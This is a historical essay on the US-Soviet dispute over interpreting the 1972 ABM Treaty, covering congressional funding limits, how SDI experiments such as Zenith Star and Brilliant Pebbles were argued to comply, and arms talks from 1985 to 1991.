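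Reagan was still keeping SDI within the narrow interpretation, but only as a policy he could change. Richard Perle, whose Pentagon office had produced the broad interpretation, had told a House committee in 1982 that he was "sorry to say" that the treaty did not expire. In *The Reagan Administration Posture Toward the ABM Treaty*, a study for Congress, Hildreth (1987) found no firm evidence that the administration intended to modify or leave the treaty, but thought it had laid the groundwork for doing so.

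Senate Republicans held up the defense bill for months. Nunn threatened to block action on Reagan's nomination of Robert Bork to the Supreme Court in response. On 11 September, at the White House's urging, the Republicans voted with the Democrats to take up the bill. A modified version of the Nunn-Levin amendment became law late in 1987, as section 225 of the defense authorization act for fiscal years 1988 and 1989.

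The law blocked SDI tests that only the broad interpretation would have allowed. Congress could impose this limit without winning the legal argument, because it can refuse to fund a test whether or not a treaty permits it. The law therefore did not settle what the treaty meant. Reagan could keep defending the broad interpretation, including in talks with the Soviets, and he could still withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice. The limit depended on Congress renewing it.

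### The condition on the next treaty

On 8 December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which covered missiles with shorter ranges than strategic ones. Reagan needed the Senate's consent to ratify it, and senators now had reason to ask whether his officials' explanations of the treaty would bind later presidents. Nunn had already threatened to demand the whole INF negotiating record before supporting ratification. The senator in the *New York Review* expected such a record to run to tens of thousands of pages, and feared that opponents would use it to delay the treaty until it failed.

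In May 1988, the Senate instead attached a condition, proposed by Biden, to its consent to the INF Treaty. Even the Justice Department accepted that express conditions generally bind a president who goes on to ratify. The condition, whose text Biden and Ritch print, required the United States to interpret the treaty according to the "common understanding" that the president and the Senate shared at the time of consent. That understanding was to come first from the treaty and the Senate's resolution, and then from authoritative statements about the text's meaning that the president and his representatives made to the Senate while seeking its consent.

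This was easier to apply than Culvahouse's test because nobody had to prove that senators had relied on a particular statement. Under such a rule, Laird's 1972 written answer would probably have been enough to establish the narrow interpretation, though the Republican staff might still have disputed how authoritative he was. The condition also did not include the secret negotiating record among the sources of the common understanding.

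A president who wanted a different interpretation of the INF Treaty would need either the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol, or an act of Congress. Where the president and the Senate had no common understanding, the president kept the usual power under American law to interpret the treaty. The Soviets did not have to accept the condition, because it governed only the American government's conduct.

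Biden and Ritch considered this a decisive rejection of the Sofaer doctrine, and politically it was. The Senate described the condition as "based on the Treaty Clauses of the Constitution", which implied that the same rule held for every treaty, but the condition applied only to the INF Treaty. The Senate could not add it retroactively to its 1972 consent to the ABM Treaty, so the practical restraint for that treaty was still the limit on test funding.

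### The Bush administration

George H. W. Bush had supported the broad interpretation during his 1988 presidential campaign, but his advisers disagreed about it. Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, had called the reinterpretation "unbefitting the United States" and recommended reaffirming the narrow interpretation. Vice President Dan Quayle and Defense Secretary Richard Cheney strongly favored the broad one, while James Baker, the secretary of state, reserved judgment.

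After a months-long review in 1989, the administration reaffirmed the broad interpretation. But it kept its tests within the narrow interpretation, and Congress renewed the funding limits with much less argument than in 1987.

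## How SDI experiments were fitted to the treaty, 1984–1993

The Reagan and Bush administrations kept SDI within the narrow interpretation, so any experiment on a mobile defense outside the laboratory needed a legal argument that it complied. Article V banned developing and testing anything in orbit or on an aircraft that could do the job of an interceptor missile, a launcher or a radar. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon agency that ran the program, wanted to find out whether such devices worked, so it designed experiments that stopped short of a banned test, some only narrowly.

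### Three categories of permitted work

The Pentagon divided lawful SDI work into three categories:

- research, which ended when a prototype or breadboard model of a component was ready to leave the laboratory for field testing;
- field tests of devices that the Pentagon held were not components, because they could not replace an interceptor, launcher or radar;
- development and testing of real components that were fixed on land, at the agreed test ranges.

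The government often described the whole program as research. *Implications of the Strategic Defense Initiative for the ABM Treaty* (Schneiter, 1986) reported that this "research phase" would last until the early 1990s, when the country could decide whether to build and test prototypes. But SDI already included outdoor tests, which had to fit one of the other two categories.

Tests of fixed, land-based components were the easiest to justify. The treaty let the United States test two ground-launched SDI interceptors at its ranges: HEDI, designed to hit warheads inside the atmosphere, and ERIS, designed to hit them above it. But even a ground-launched test could cause a dispute. In the Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983 and 1984, an interceptor flew from Kwajalein on two stages of a Minuteman I, a retired ICBM. The Soviets complained that the Americans were giving ICBMs the ability to stop missiles,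 which Article VI forbade. The Americans replied that they had heavily modified the rockets, which no longer looked like working ICBMs. The reply was reasonable, but the Americans would probably not have accepted it if the Soviets had turned one of their own ICBMs into an interceptor.

Most of the arguments were about devices that the Pentagon said were not components. In early 1987, Holmes and Weinrod counted thirteen SDI projects that gathered data without building a prototype of a mobile component. Six were on lasers and other beam weapons, and seven were on sensors and interceptors.

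The Federation of American Scientists' *Clarifying ABM Treaty Ambiguities* (1987) explains that the narrow interpretation could be read in two ways. The restrictive reading applies Article V to devices with even rudimentary missile defense abilities, while the permissive reading applies it only to devices with all the characteristics of a component. The Reagan administration had used the permissive reading in its reports to Congress since early 1985. The Federation found that reading unconvincing but conceded that the treaty's text did not clearly settle the matter.

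### Who judged compliance

The Defense Department wanted the experiments and was also formally responsible for deciding whether they complied with the treaty, though it consulted other agencies. SDIO needed impressive demonstrations to keep its political support, but the treaty barred it from testing anything in space that had a real ability to stop missiles.

Congress received a summary of the results, for instance in the appendix on treaty compliance in the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1987). But the Pentagon kept its definitions of the treaty's key terms secret and did not discuss them with the Soviets. Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty, said in 1985 that the administration's account of SDI's compliance read like "the work of expert tax lawyers".

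In a partly declassified 1988 memorandum approving a space laser test, Pentagon officials asked whether the experiment would amount to testing in an ABM mode, whether the weapon could replace an interceptor missile, and whether the sensors could replace a radar. A yes to any of these would have made the test illegal.

### Delta 180 and targets in orbit

In the Delta 180 experiment of September 1986, a Delta rocket put two satellites into orbit, and one of them attacked the other. The target fired its own rocket during the attack to imitate an accelerating Soviet missile.

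The legal case depended on the target being a satellite. The treaty did not ban antisatellite weapons, and both countries had tested them, but neither had treated those tests as missile defense tests. The attacking satellite would also have made a poor missile interceptor. It reached about three kilometers per second, while planners wanted a working interceptor to reach five to ten. It could find its target only because the target broadcast its position and carried a reflector that made it thousands of times easier to see on radar.

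The objection came from the Agreed Statement of 1978, under which a test was in an ABM mode if the target moved like a strategic missile "over the portions of the flight trajectory involved in testing". A satellite firing its rocket in space moves much like the last stage of an ICBM, and SDIO's director, James Abrahamson, had called the target "analogous to the upper stage of a Soviet ICBM while it was thrusting". The Soviets reportedly complained at the next session of the Standing Consultative Commission.

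Hitting a satellite is much easier than stopping a missile attack. A satellite's path is predictable, so whoever is targeting it can plan for weeks and choose when to strike. A missile defense might have to deal with thousands of objects within minutes, at a time the enemy chose. SDIO's engineers therefore learned something from Delta 180 about homing in on an accelerating target, but little about whether a defense would work in a war.

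### The Zenith Star laser

Zenith Star was a plan to put a large laser in orbit in the 1990s and fire it at rockets. Its estimated cost was $2 billion. It would combine Alpha, a chemical laser with a potential power of at least two megawatts, with a mirror four meters across to focus the beam.

The best measure of a laser weapon is its brightness, the power it can concentrate into a narrow cone. Zenith Star's brightness would have been about 10¹⁸ watts per steradian (steradians measure how wide the cone is). Dividing the brightness by the square of the distance gives the power per square meter at the target. At 500 kilometers that is 10¹⁸ ÷ (5 × 10⁵)², or four million watts per square meter, so a two-megawatt beam would cover a spot of half a square meter. At 1,000 kilometers the spot would be four times as large and the heating a quarter as strong. Such a laser could have destroyed the missiles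 of the time, which had no protection against lasers, from hundreds of kilometers away.

The Pentagon nevertheless judged the experiment "fully compliant" in the 1988 memorandum. Officials argued that it would not be a test in an ABM mode because the target rockets would be closer to the laser than most missiles in a real attack, would move more slowly relative to it, and would accelerate downward instead of upward. These differences did little to support this argument, since the 1978 definition concerned the target's trajectory, not its distance from the weapon. And if making the target accelerate downward were enough to make a test legal, a country could have learned nearly everything it needed to know from legal tests.

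Officials said the laser itself was too weak to destroy several missiles one after another in the short time available. That was true, but an interceptor missile destroys only one target, and the Pentagon's own standard was whether a device could replace an interceptor. The officials also said the laser needed half an hour of preparation and ran on batteries that took a day to recharge, but the treaty did not exempt a weapon because its batteries recharged slowly.

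Their best argument was that the laser turned too slowly to hold its beam on a passing missile. But the Soviets could not have checked this without a close inspection, and it was unclear how quickly engineers could have fixed the problem. Even a laser that turned too slowly might have been a breadboard model, and Smith had told the Senate that the United States could not field-test breadboard models.

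The sensors raised a similar problem. During the high-power shots, Zenith Star would use simple sensors that could follow only targets with beacons and reflectors. At other times the big mirror would serve as a telescope. Officials said the telescope had too narrow a view to replace a radar and could track only "cooperative targets". A year later SDIO described the planned targets as "unaugmented and uncooperative".

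*Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, says the Pentagon found that the Zenith Star test complied with the narrow interpretation. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who had written a classified study of SDI testing and the treaty, found it "very unclear whether and how" the test could comply. Early in 1990, SDIO added a smaller experiment with much weaker lasers, planned for the mid-1990s. This experiment raised few legal problems, but SDIO's director, George Monahan, said that if it went well, Zenith Star might become "something closer to a weapons-grade prototype", which would have been even harder to defend.

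### The Airborne Optical Adjunct

The Airborne Optical Adjunct was a Boeing 767 with a three-ton infrared telescope. SDIO planned to fly it near Kwajalein to track warheads and decoys at the end of their flights. The treaty allowed the aircraft only if it was an adjunct, meaning that it assisted a radar without replacing it, and SDIO chose the name to assert that it was one.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon argued that a 767 could not stay in the air long enough to be useful in a defense. The Federation answered that the plane could fly for about ten hours, the same as the Air Force's radar planes, and that contractors had estimated fewer than forty aircraft would be enough for a working system. The Pentagon also argued that the aircraft had limited computing power, but the Federation answered that the Soviets could not have checked this from outside.

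The Pentagon also argued that a sensor was not a component unless it could do a radar's whole job alone. The Federation applied this rule to Nike-Zeus, an early American missile defense with separate radars to find targets, pick out decoys, track the warhead and track the interceptor. None of them could have run the defense alone, so each would have been an adjunct to the others and the system would have had no radar components.

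SDIO kept changing its description of what the aircraft could do. At first it said that the telescope would find targets at long range, track them and pass them to a radar on the ground. The largest radar in the Safeguard system, which was plainly a component under the treaty, had the same job. In 1988 SDIO told Les Aspin, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, that the aircraft could not manage "acquisition and closed loop tracking of an uncooperative target". In closed-loop tracking, a sensor uses each measurement to keep itself pointed at the target. SDIO's legal case rested on this limitation, but by the following year it was adding the missing ability.

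### Brilliant Pebbles

Brilliant Pebbles were to be small interceptors that orbited the earth separately and found missiles with their own sensors. In the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990), Defense Secretary Richard Cheney called the concept one of the program's biggest breakthroughs. He estimated it would cut the cost of a first defense from $69 billion to about $55 billion.

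A Pebble was an interceptor missile, so testing one in orbit would have violated Article V. SDIO instead planned about a dozen flights for 1990 to 1992. In each, a rocket from Kwajalein would carry a Pebble into space and let it fall back. From the summer of 1991, the Pebble would try to hit a strategic missile on the way down. The United States had long understood "space-based" to mean in orbit, and on that reading a device launched this way was fixed and land-based.

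The Pentagon accepted that field-testing a complete prototype of a weapon designed for space counted as development, which the treaty banned, even if the prototype never went into orbit. SDIO therefore left out the Pebble's main rocket and tested only the front end, which held the sensors and small steering engines. A rocket launched from the ground supplied nearly all of its speed.

Testing interceptors while they fell, rather than in orbit, probably satisfied the ban on space-based interceptors but defeated much of its purpose. If the Soviets had done the same, they could have perfected an interceptor in falling tests and needed only a few flights in orbit before deploying it. The sensors were harder to excuse because they would guide an interceptor to a strategic missile without a radar's help, and so appeared to be replacing a radar in a test that was clearly in an ABM mode. The 1978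 Agreed Statement reportedly required the two governments to discuss how its definition applied if either built an interceptor that needed no radar guidance. As of 1990, the United States had refused to do so.

Five other projects raised similar questions:

| Project | What it would do | Case for its legality | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Match | Send infrared sensors up from Shemya Island, Alaska, to observe Soviet missile tests | The sensors could not replace a radar | Shemya was not an agreed test range, and the Soviets asked to inspect it in 1988 |
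| Starlab | Track rockets from the space shuttle with a telescope and low-power lasers | The lasers could destroy nothing, and the telescope worked only at short range | It would practice moving from a rocket's flame to its body, a skill the Pentagon considered critical for guiding a laser weapon |
| Boost Surveillance and Tracking System | Detect and track rising missiles from a satellite | The first satellite's computers and radio links could not direct interceptors | The Soviets could not check this, and the telescope would be fully capable |
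| Pegasus | Use a particle beam in orbit to tell warheads from decoys | It would help a radar but could not search the sky or guide an interceptor | A bright enough beam could destroy a missile |
| Ground-based free-electron laser | Fire from White Sands, in later tests by way of mirrors in orbit | The laser was fixed on land at an agreed range | The mirrors would be part of the weapon, and they would be in space |

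### Scowcroft's test

In 1988, shortly before he became Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft warned against arguing that an experiment was legal because its hardware was too weak to be a real weapon or because its target resembled a satellite. He proposed asking instead, "Would we raise objections if we saw the Soviets conducting the same test?"

Zenith Star fails this test badly. If the Soviets had put a two-megawatt laser and a four-meter mirror into orbit and fired at rockets, American analysts would have seen a weapon under development, without knowing how fast it turned or how long its batteries lasted. The United States would very likely also have protested a Soviet version of the Airborne Optical Adjunct, since the Reagan administration had called even Flat Twin, a radar that took months to move and set up, a potential violation of the ban on mobile components.

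Delta 181, an experiment in February 1988, easily complied with the treaty. A Delta rocket released fourteen objects in space, including imitation warheads, decoys and four small rockets. Infrared, ultraviolet and other sensors on the Delta's second stage recorded their appearance. The experiment included no attempt to hit a target, and none of the equipment could have served in a defense.

Scowcroft's standard would rule out harmless experiments if applied by a government that complains about everything, and in the 1980s the Americans complained readily. But the standard made officials judge a test by what the other country could observe, whereas the Pentagon's arguments often depended on facts that only the Pentagon knew.

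### What the ban cost SDI

Holmes and Weinrod argued that the narrow interpretation ruled out SDI's most essential experiments. It restricted sensors in space and prevented testing the Airborne Optical Adjunct with an ERIS interceptor, although the two might have to operate together in combat. They considered such tests necessary because parts that work separately may fail as a system.

The treaty hampered SDI's experiments. Because of it, the Pebbles were to fly without their main rockets, and Zenith Star's targets were to accelerate downward. It may also have deterred other experiments without leaving a record, since engineers seldom propose an experiment they know their lawyers will reject or, after 1987, one that Congress had refused to fund.

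Major tests that the Pentagon dropped because of the treaty alone are much harder to find. The Boost Surveillance and Tracking System, a satellite, comes closest. In December 1989 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, recommended a drastic review of its design. The board mentioned "ABM Treaty problems", but it also called the satellite large, complex and technically risky. Monahan had testified that the missile defense system no longer strictly needed such a capable satellite, because Brilliant Pebbles could in theory find missiles themselves.

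Zenith Star had legal approval before it had a working laser. In April 1989, GAO reported that the laser research was up to two years behind schedule and that SDIO had cut or reduced some of the work. SDIO had built the laser, Alpha, but had not yet produced a beam with it and had no finished tracking system. The mirror needed repairs and would have to be modified to operate in space. Alpha first fired that month.

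For comparison, the treaty allowed the United States to build and test the free-electron laser at White Sands at full power, as long as it did not use mirrors in space. In 1987 the Federation of American Scientists listed a ten-megawatt version for 1991, but by 1990 budget cuts had reduced the laser to 1.5 megawatts, with tests planned for the mid-to-late 1990s. SDIO also reduced the airborne telescope's capability to save money, and the project still ran over budget.

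In *A Shield in Space* (1989), Sanford Lakoff and Herbert York, who had been the Pentagon's first director of research and engineering, thought the technology itself was the main obstacle. They concluded that SDI had so far shown only that a comprehensive defense would not be available in the foreseeable future. The Aspen Strategy Group, a panel of security experts that included Scowcroft, said in 1988 that the narrow interpretation "would not seriously hamper a sensible research and development program for another decade".

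Even on that estimate, the treaty could still interfere eventually. A country that wanted to deploy interceptors in orbit would first have to test them there, and SDI's plans for a first defense would have required such tests by the mid-to-late 1990s. The disagreement was therefore largely about how soon SDI would have something worth testing in full, and on that question the evidence favors the Aspen group. Even Cheney, who strongly preferred the broad interpretation, wrote in 1990 that SDI could support a decision on deployment within three years if Congress funded it adequately. The Pentagon had designed the program he was describing to comply with the narrow interpretation.

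Congress did not provide that level of support, and the program's aims changed. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO)'s *1991 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* describes a turn toward protection against limited strikes. In 1993, GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* reported that SDIO needed another $777 million and four years before anyone could decide whether to fund full demonstrations of the space-based laser, the particle beam and their tracking equipment. SDIO had requested $103 million for all its work on beam weapons in fiscal year 1994. The Army, which had taken over the free-electron laser, gave it no money that year.

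## US-Soviet talks on redrawing the line, 1985–1991

While the Pentagon judged whether its own SDI experiments complied with the ABM Treaty, American and Soviet negotiators in Geneva discussed what the treaty should allow. Their Defense and Space Talks opened in March 1985, alongside talks on offensive nuclear weapons. Henry Cooper, one of the American negotiators, later described a deadlock in which the United States wanted to deploy effective defenses as soon as possible and the Soviet Union wanted to stop it. Much of the argument was therefore about how early in its development a space weapon should become illegal.

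### The proposal to ban research

The Soviets began by asking for limits on a much earlier stage of weapons work than the treaty restricted. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told an American senator in January 1985 that a ban on testing would not be enough, because "research is ninety percent" of developing a weapon. In the first two rounds of talks, from March to July, Soviet negotiators proposed banning the "development (including scientific research), testing and deployment of space-strike arms". The CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* (1986) explains that "space-strike arms" meant all weapons based in space and any weapon on earth that could hit an object in orbit. The proposal therefore covered antisatellite weapons as well as missile defenses.

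In informal discussions, the Soviets said they would allow basic research and exploratory research, which might include testing whether a technology could work as a weapon. They wanted to ban "purposeful" research, which scientists did under military contract to create a specific weapon. This distinction had the same weakness as the one between using a radar to record a test and using it to practice missile defense, because two physicists can do the same laser experiment for different purposes and an outsider would see no difference.

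Gromyko admitted that nobody could check what scientists wrote inside a laboratory, and suggested the ban might start with outdoor tests. Mikhail Gorbachev took a similar position in an interview with *Time* magazine that August. He wanted to stop Pentagon projects once models and prototypes appeared and tests moved outdoors, and said satellites that could read car license plates could certainly monitor field tests. If work stopped at that point, he argued, interest in the later stages "will evaporate".

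The Soviets' formal proposal included limits on research through 1985, but they dropped those limits the following spring, partly because of the problem of verification. *SDI and the Lawyers* (Kaman, Loprest and colleagues, 1989) quotes a Pentagon official, Richard Godwin, who testified that neither country's delegation in earlier arms talks had thought limits on research could be verified. By October 1985 a Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, was saying that "what cannot be observed does not exist".

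Another reason was that the ABM Treaty did not limit research, as the Soviet defense minister had told his own legislature in 1972. This became awkward once the Soviets suspected that Washington was considering the broad interpretation, because they wanted to defend the treaty as written and could not easily do so while demanding limits on research.

The proposal had also been poorly received in the West. Gorbachev complained to two visiting senators that the White House, Congress and the American press had exploited it. In July 1985, three days after Gromyko was replaced as foreign minister, Gorbachev wrote to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group. He called for both countries to reaffirm the treaty but did not mention banning research.

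### Mockups and test models

In place of research, the Soviets proposed to ban building the first physical versions of a weapon. By the summer of 1986 they had put forward definitions of the main terms:

- A *component* was any space-based device that could be part of an ABM system and could track strategic missiles, guide weapons toward them or destroy them.
- A *mockup* "could" be a simplified version of a weapon under development, for checking how the design would operate.
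- A *test model* "could" be a device exactly like the weapon under development, for checking that it met its specifications. The Soviets said this was almost the same as an American prototype.

| Round | Weapons covered | Where the ban would start | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–July 1985 | All space-strike arms | "Purposeful" research, though the Soviets hinted they would settle for outdoor tests | Satellites and other national technical means, for outdoor tests |
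| January–March 1986 | All space-strike arms | The "appearance" of mockups and test models, even indoors | Open laboratories |
| May–June 1986 | Space-based ABM systems and components, with separate bans for other space weapons | Building or testing mockups and test models, indoors or outdoors | National technical means outdoors, open laboratories indoors |

The Soviets presented the change as a concession, but the CIA concluded that they were still trying to ban the same activities. The new proposals were stricter about mockups, which the Soviets had been prepared to allow indoors in 1985 but not in 1986.

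The Soviet definition of a component addressed a real gap in the treaty, which asked only whether a device could substitute for an interceptor, launcher or radar. The Soviets pointed out that this test was hard to apply in space. A satellite with a telescope and a laser might do the work of all three. Under the Soviet definition, a satellite that could track missiles for a defense would be a component even if its computers could not direct interceptors, the limitation the Pentagon had cited to excuse its Boost Surveillance and Tracking System. But the definition might also have covered satellites that only warned of an attack, which both countries already had.

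The word "mockup" caused more confusion because the two countries developed weapons in different orders. In the Soviet Union, scientific institutes did the research and could build an "experimental model" to show that an idea worked. If the government approved the weapon for full-scale development, a design bureau built mockups. A Soviet mockup therefore suggested that the government intended to produce the weapon. American contractors often built and tested mockups before the military had chosen a design or approved full-scale development.

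A ban on mockups could therefore have stopped the two countries at different points. If a Soviet institute and an American company each built a rough version of an orbiting laser to see whether it worked, the Soviets might have called theirs an experimental model and continued, while the American one counted as an illegal mockup. The Soviet negotiators were unsure of the terms, and in 1985 they had put "experimental models" on the list of things to ban. The CIA thought most of the ambiguity came from attempts to describe American programs in Soviet vocabulary, and did not see it as a trick.

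The proposals would still have favored the Soviets. They left both countries free to develop and test fixed, land-based defenses, including lasers, and the CIA considered the Soviets relatively strong in that area.

### Open laboratories

A ban on indoor mockups would require inspectors. In the autumn of 1985 the United States had proposed "open laboratories", which would let each country visit the other's space-weapons research facilities and clear up misunderstandings about the work. The proposal would not have limited the work. At the end of the Geneva summit that November, Gorbachev answered that the Soviet Union would open its laboratories, but only to verify an agreement banning an arms race in space.

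Each government offered inspections on terms that suited it. The American proposal would have reassured the Soviets about SDI while letting it continue, and the Soviet proposal included a ban that would have stopped most of it. Even so, Gorbachev's offer to let Americans into laboratories was a large change from 1972, when negotiators left laboratory work unrestricted because satellites could not see inside the buildings. Inspectors would still have had to know which laboratories to visit and how to recognize a mockup, which was difficult because the two countries used the word "mockup" differently.

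### Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. By the last session they were discussing eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years, and both were willing to stay in the ABM Treaty during that time. They could not agree on what SDI work to allow in the meantime.

The final American text let both countries continue "research, development and testing which is permitted by the ABM Treaty". This did not resolve the dispute, because the two governments disagreed about what the treaty permitted. Gorbachev's text prohibited "the testing in space of all space components" of missile defense, "except research and testing conducted in laboratories".

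The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) and the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), agree on most of what followed. Gorbachev asked whether the Americans had left out laboratories on purpose, and Reagan said they had. Reagan believed confining the work to laboratories would kill SDI, because researchers eventually "must go outdoors" to try out what they have made. He had promised the American public not to give up the program, and he asked Gorbachev not to reject the whole agreement over one word.

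Gorbachev replied that SDI could continue and that ten years of laboratory work ought to be enough. He feared that the United States would use the decade to test a space-based defense and have it ready to deploy just as the Soviet Union gave up its last missiles. He said people in Moscow would call him a fool if he agreed to that.

It is unclear how strict Gorbachev's condition was. He said repeatedly that testing could take place only in laboratories. In a later State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Paul Nitze recalled that the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had seemed to rule out all activity outside laboratories. But Gorbachev's written text mentioned only tests in space, and the Federation of American Scientists quotes a Soviet draft that expressly allowed tests of fixed, land-based systems to continue. According to the Soviet transcript, Gorbachev said near the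 end that he would sign "in two minutes" if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space.

According to the American memorandum, he also suggested adding the word "experimental", to include mockups, prototypes and samples, as long as the work stayed in laboratories. The Soviet transcript does not include this suggestion. Reagan did not ask him what he meant, but if he meant to allow mockups in laboratories, he was giving up the limit his negotiators had proposed that spring.

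Reagan was confused about the treaty too. He told Gorbachev that one interpretation was liberal and the other limited work strictly to laboratories, but the narrow interpretation had never been that strict. According to the Federation, a laboratory-only rule would have banned SDI tests such as those of a ground-based radar at Kwajalein and a powerful laser at White Sands, both of which the treaty allowed.

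George Shultz was therefore right on one point when he told reporters that day that Gorbachev had proposed "to change the ABM treaty, not to interpret it" (Los Angeles Times, *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*, 1986). But the American text would also have left the United States free to follow the broad interpretation, so Gorbachev had good reason to want something more specific.

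The tests in space that Reagan was protecting were probably less urgent than he thought. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks of early 1987 includes a conversation between Nitze and Sidney Drell, an American physicist. Drell thought that for about a decade, neither interpretation of the treaty would delay necessary SDI work. The guidance package of a space-based interceptor weighed some 20 pounds, and engineers had to cut that to about two, mostly through laboratory work. They would need to test against a target on an ICBM's trajectory only at the end. Nitze answered that his contacts in the program said they needed realistic tests sooner.

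### Thresholds for devices in space

After Reykjavik, scientists on both sides looked for a better limit than confining tests to the laboratory. Early in 1987 Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested to Nitze that the two governments agree on a numerical limit for each kind of device, such as a maximum brightness for lasers. They could test devices below the limit in space, but more powerful ones only on the ground. The treaty already set such a limit for large radars. In April Gorbachev publicly suggested that experts from both countries agree on "the list of devices" that neither could put into space.

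The idea appealed to Nitze, who had noticed that the treaty did not define a "component" for new technologies. He had already discussed it with Allan Mense, SDIO's chief scientist. According to a memorandum by Nitze from late 1986, Mense suggested that neither country put a mirror larger than ten meters across in space for the next seven years. In January, Mense proposed drawing the line for lasers and other beam weapons at a few megawatts of power and optics about five meters wide, according to *Memorandum From the Special Assistant to the Deputy Secretary of State (Timbie)* (Timbie, 1987). The Federation of American Scientists published its own limits in September 1987.

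Zenith Star, with its two-megawatt laser, four-meter mirror and brightness of about 10¹⁸ watts per steradian, shows how much depended on the choice of numerical limits.

| Proposed limit | Who suggested it | Zenith Star |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors in space no wider than 10 meters, for seven years | Mense | Allowed |
| A few megawatts of power and optics about 5 meters wide | Mense | Probably allowed |
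| Brightness of 10¹⁹ watts per steradian | Federation of American Scientists | Allowed |
| Mirror area of 5 square meters | Federation of American Scientists | Banned, with a mirror of about 12.6 square meters |

The ten-meter limit was especially loose. For a given power and wavelength, a laser's brightness increases with the square of the mirror's width, so a ten-meter mirror would have made Zenith Star's beam about six times as bright. The beam could then have heated a missile 1,250 kilometers away as strongly as the planned beam could at 500 kilometers.

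The Federation's brightness limit was also generous, since it estimated that a laser needed only about 10¹⁶ watts per steradian to be somewhat useful against missiles. It set the limit higher because an effective defense would need lasers hundreds or thousands of times brighter than the limit, and it thought this gap would leave five to ten years of warning. The mirror limit did more to restrict Zenith Star, and would just have allowed the Hubble Space Telescope, whose mirror is 2.4 meters across.

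For interceptors, the Federation proposed banning any test above 40 kilometers in which one object came within ten kilometers of another at more than ten meters per second. Spacecraft dock more slowly than that, so the rule would have allowed docking. It would have banned satellite attacks like Delta 180, but also tests of the ground-launched ERIS interceptor, which the treaty plainly allowed.

There were several technical objections to thresholds:

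- Engineers could design around them. They could test a powerful laser at reduced power, or make several small mirrors work together as one large mirror. Mense wanted to keep the second option open, so he objected to any limit on mirrors of a certain size "or equivalent capability".
- Some numbers were hard to check. The Federation suggested putting automatic stations near lasers on the ground to measure the light that the air scattered from their beams, but a laser firing in space has no air around it.
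- Infrared telescopes had no good threshold. Their usefulness in a missile defense depended largely on detectors and computers that outsiders could not see, and astronomers and satellite trackers needed mirrors of similar size.

None of these problems necessarily made limits on weapons unworkable. Most civilian lasers were millions of times dimmer than a useful weapon, so a low limit could have worked even with large measurement errors. The problem with sensors was more serious, because a country could develop good ones lawfully and add interceptors later.

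The two governments also needed to agree on what "in space" meant. The Soviets suggested that space began 100 kilometers up, and some American officials wanted a higher boundary. A ban on testing space-based devices might have covered only those that went into orbit, while a ban on all testing in space would also have covered a device that a rocket carried up and let fall back, as in the tests SDIO later planned for Brilliant Pebbles.

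The two governments never negotiated numerical limits on testing. In January 1987 they set up a working group in Geneva on what the treaty permitted, but a presidential directive forbade the American delegates to discuss the treaty's limits on testing in detail, so they could only repeat the broad interpretation. SDIO's director, James Abrahamson, was reluctant to discuss limits even with Nitze, who thought Abrahamson was under pressure from the Pentagon's leaders. By March SDIO was refusing to tell Nitze's staff which tests it wanted to do under the broad interpretation. By the end of the year the Soviets had stopped pressing for a list, perhaps because they thought negotiating one would take too long.

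### The wording of December 1987

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Washington and signed the INF Treaty. They also wanted to make progress on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would cut long-range nuclear forces. The Soviets had said they would not complete START without strict limits on missile defense, so the two sides wrote a statement on the ABM Treaty that both could accept.

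The two sides agreed on a joint statement by cutting words from each other's proposals. The Soviets wanted to observe the treaty "as signed and ratified in 1972", which referred to the narrow interpretation. The Americans wanted to allow "testing as required in space". The final statement referred to the treaty "as signed in 1972" and to "testing as required". Cutting "and ratified" removed the reference to what Nixon's officials had told the Senate, and cutting "in space" removed the endorsement of the tests that the Soviets opposed most. Kaman and colleagues describe the result as "agreeing to disagree". The Reagan administration said that the statement allowed SDI tests in space, but Gorbachev disagreed.

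The statement also provided for a period in which neither country would withdraw from the treaty. After that, each could "decide its course of action". The Americans took this as permission to deploy defenses. The Soviets thought the treaty would remain in force, and that they could leave START if the United States broke it. American officials had disagreed about this that March, when Fred Iklé of the Pentagon insisted that the limits on deployment would lapse and Nitze said they would still apply. Max Kampelman, a senior American negotiator, admitted that the summit had amounted to "kicking the can down the road".

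In 1988 the United States asked for more than the broad interpretation allowed. It proposed letting each country deploy any kind of ABM sensor in space and keep up to fifteen satellites there for testing ABM weapons. A National Security Council paper defined such a satellite as a platform for testing a device that could substitute for an interceptor missile. The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought Soviet agreement would help win congressional support for SDI.

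The treaty also allowed fifteen launchers at test ranges, but fifteen satellites could have been a much larger force. In late 1986 Mense had described a possible defense with seven or eight weapons on each satellite. Fifteen such satellites would have carried 105 to 120 weapons, more than the 100 interceptors the treaty allowed for an entire defense. The Soviets rejected the proposal.

In September 1989, when Shevardnadze met Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming, the Soviets agreed to complete START without settling the dispute over the ABM Treaty. They warned that they would treat any violation of the narrow interpretation as grounds for leaving START. The two governments also dropped the idea of a fixed period during which neither could withdraw from the ABM Treaty. The Soviets probably lost little by no longer holding out for a settlement, since Congress was refusing to fund tests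 outside the narrow interpretation and SDI was years from needing most of them. The threat to leave START gave later American presidents another reason to keep to the narrow interpretation.

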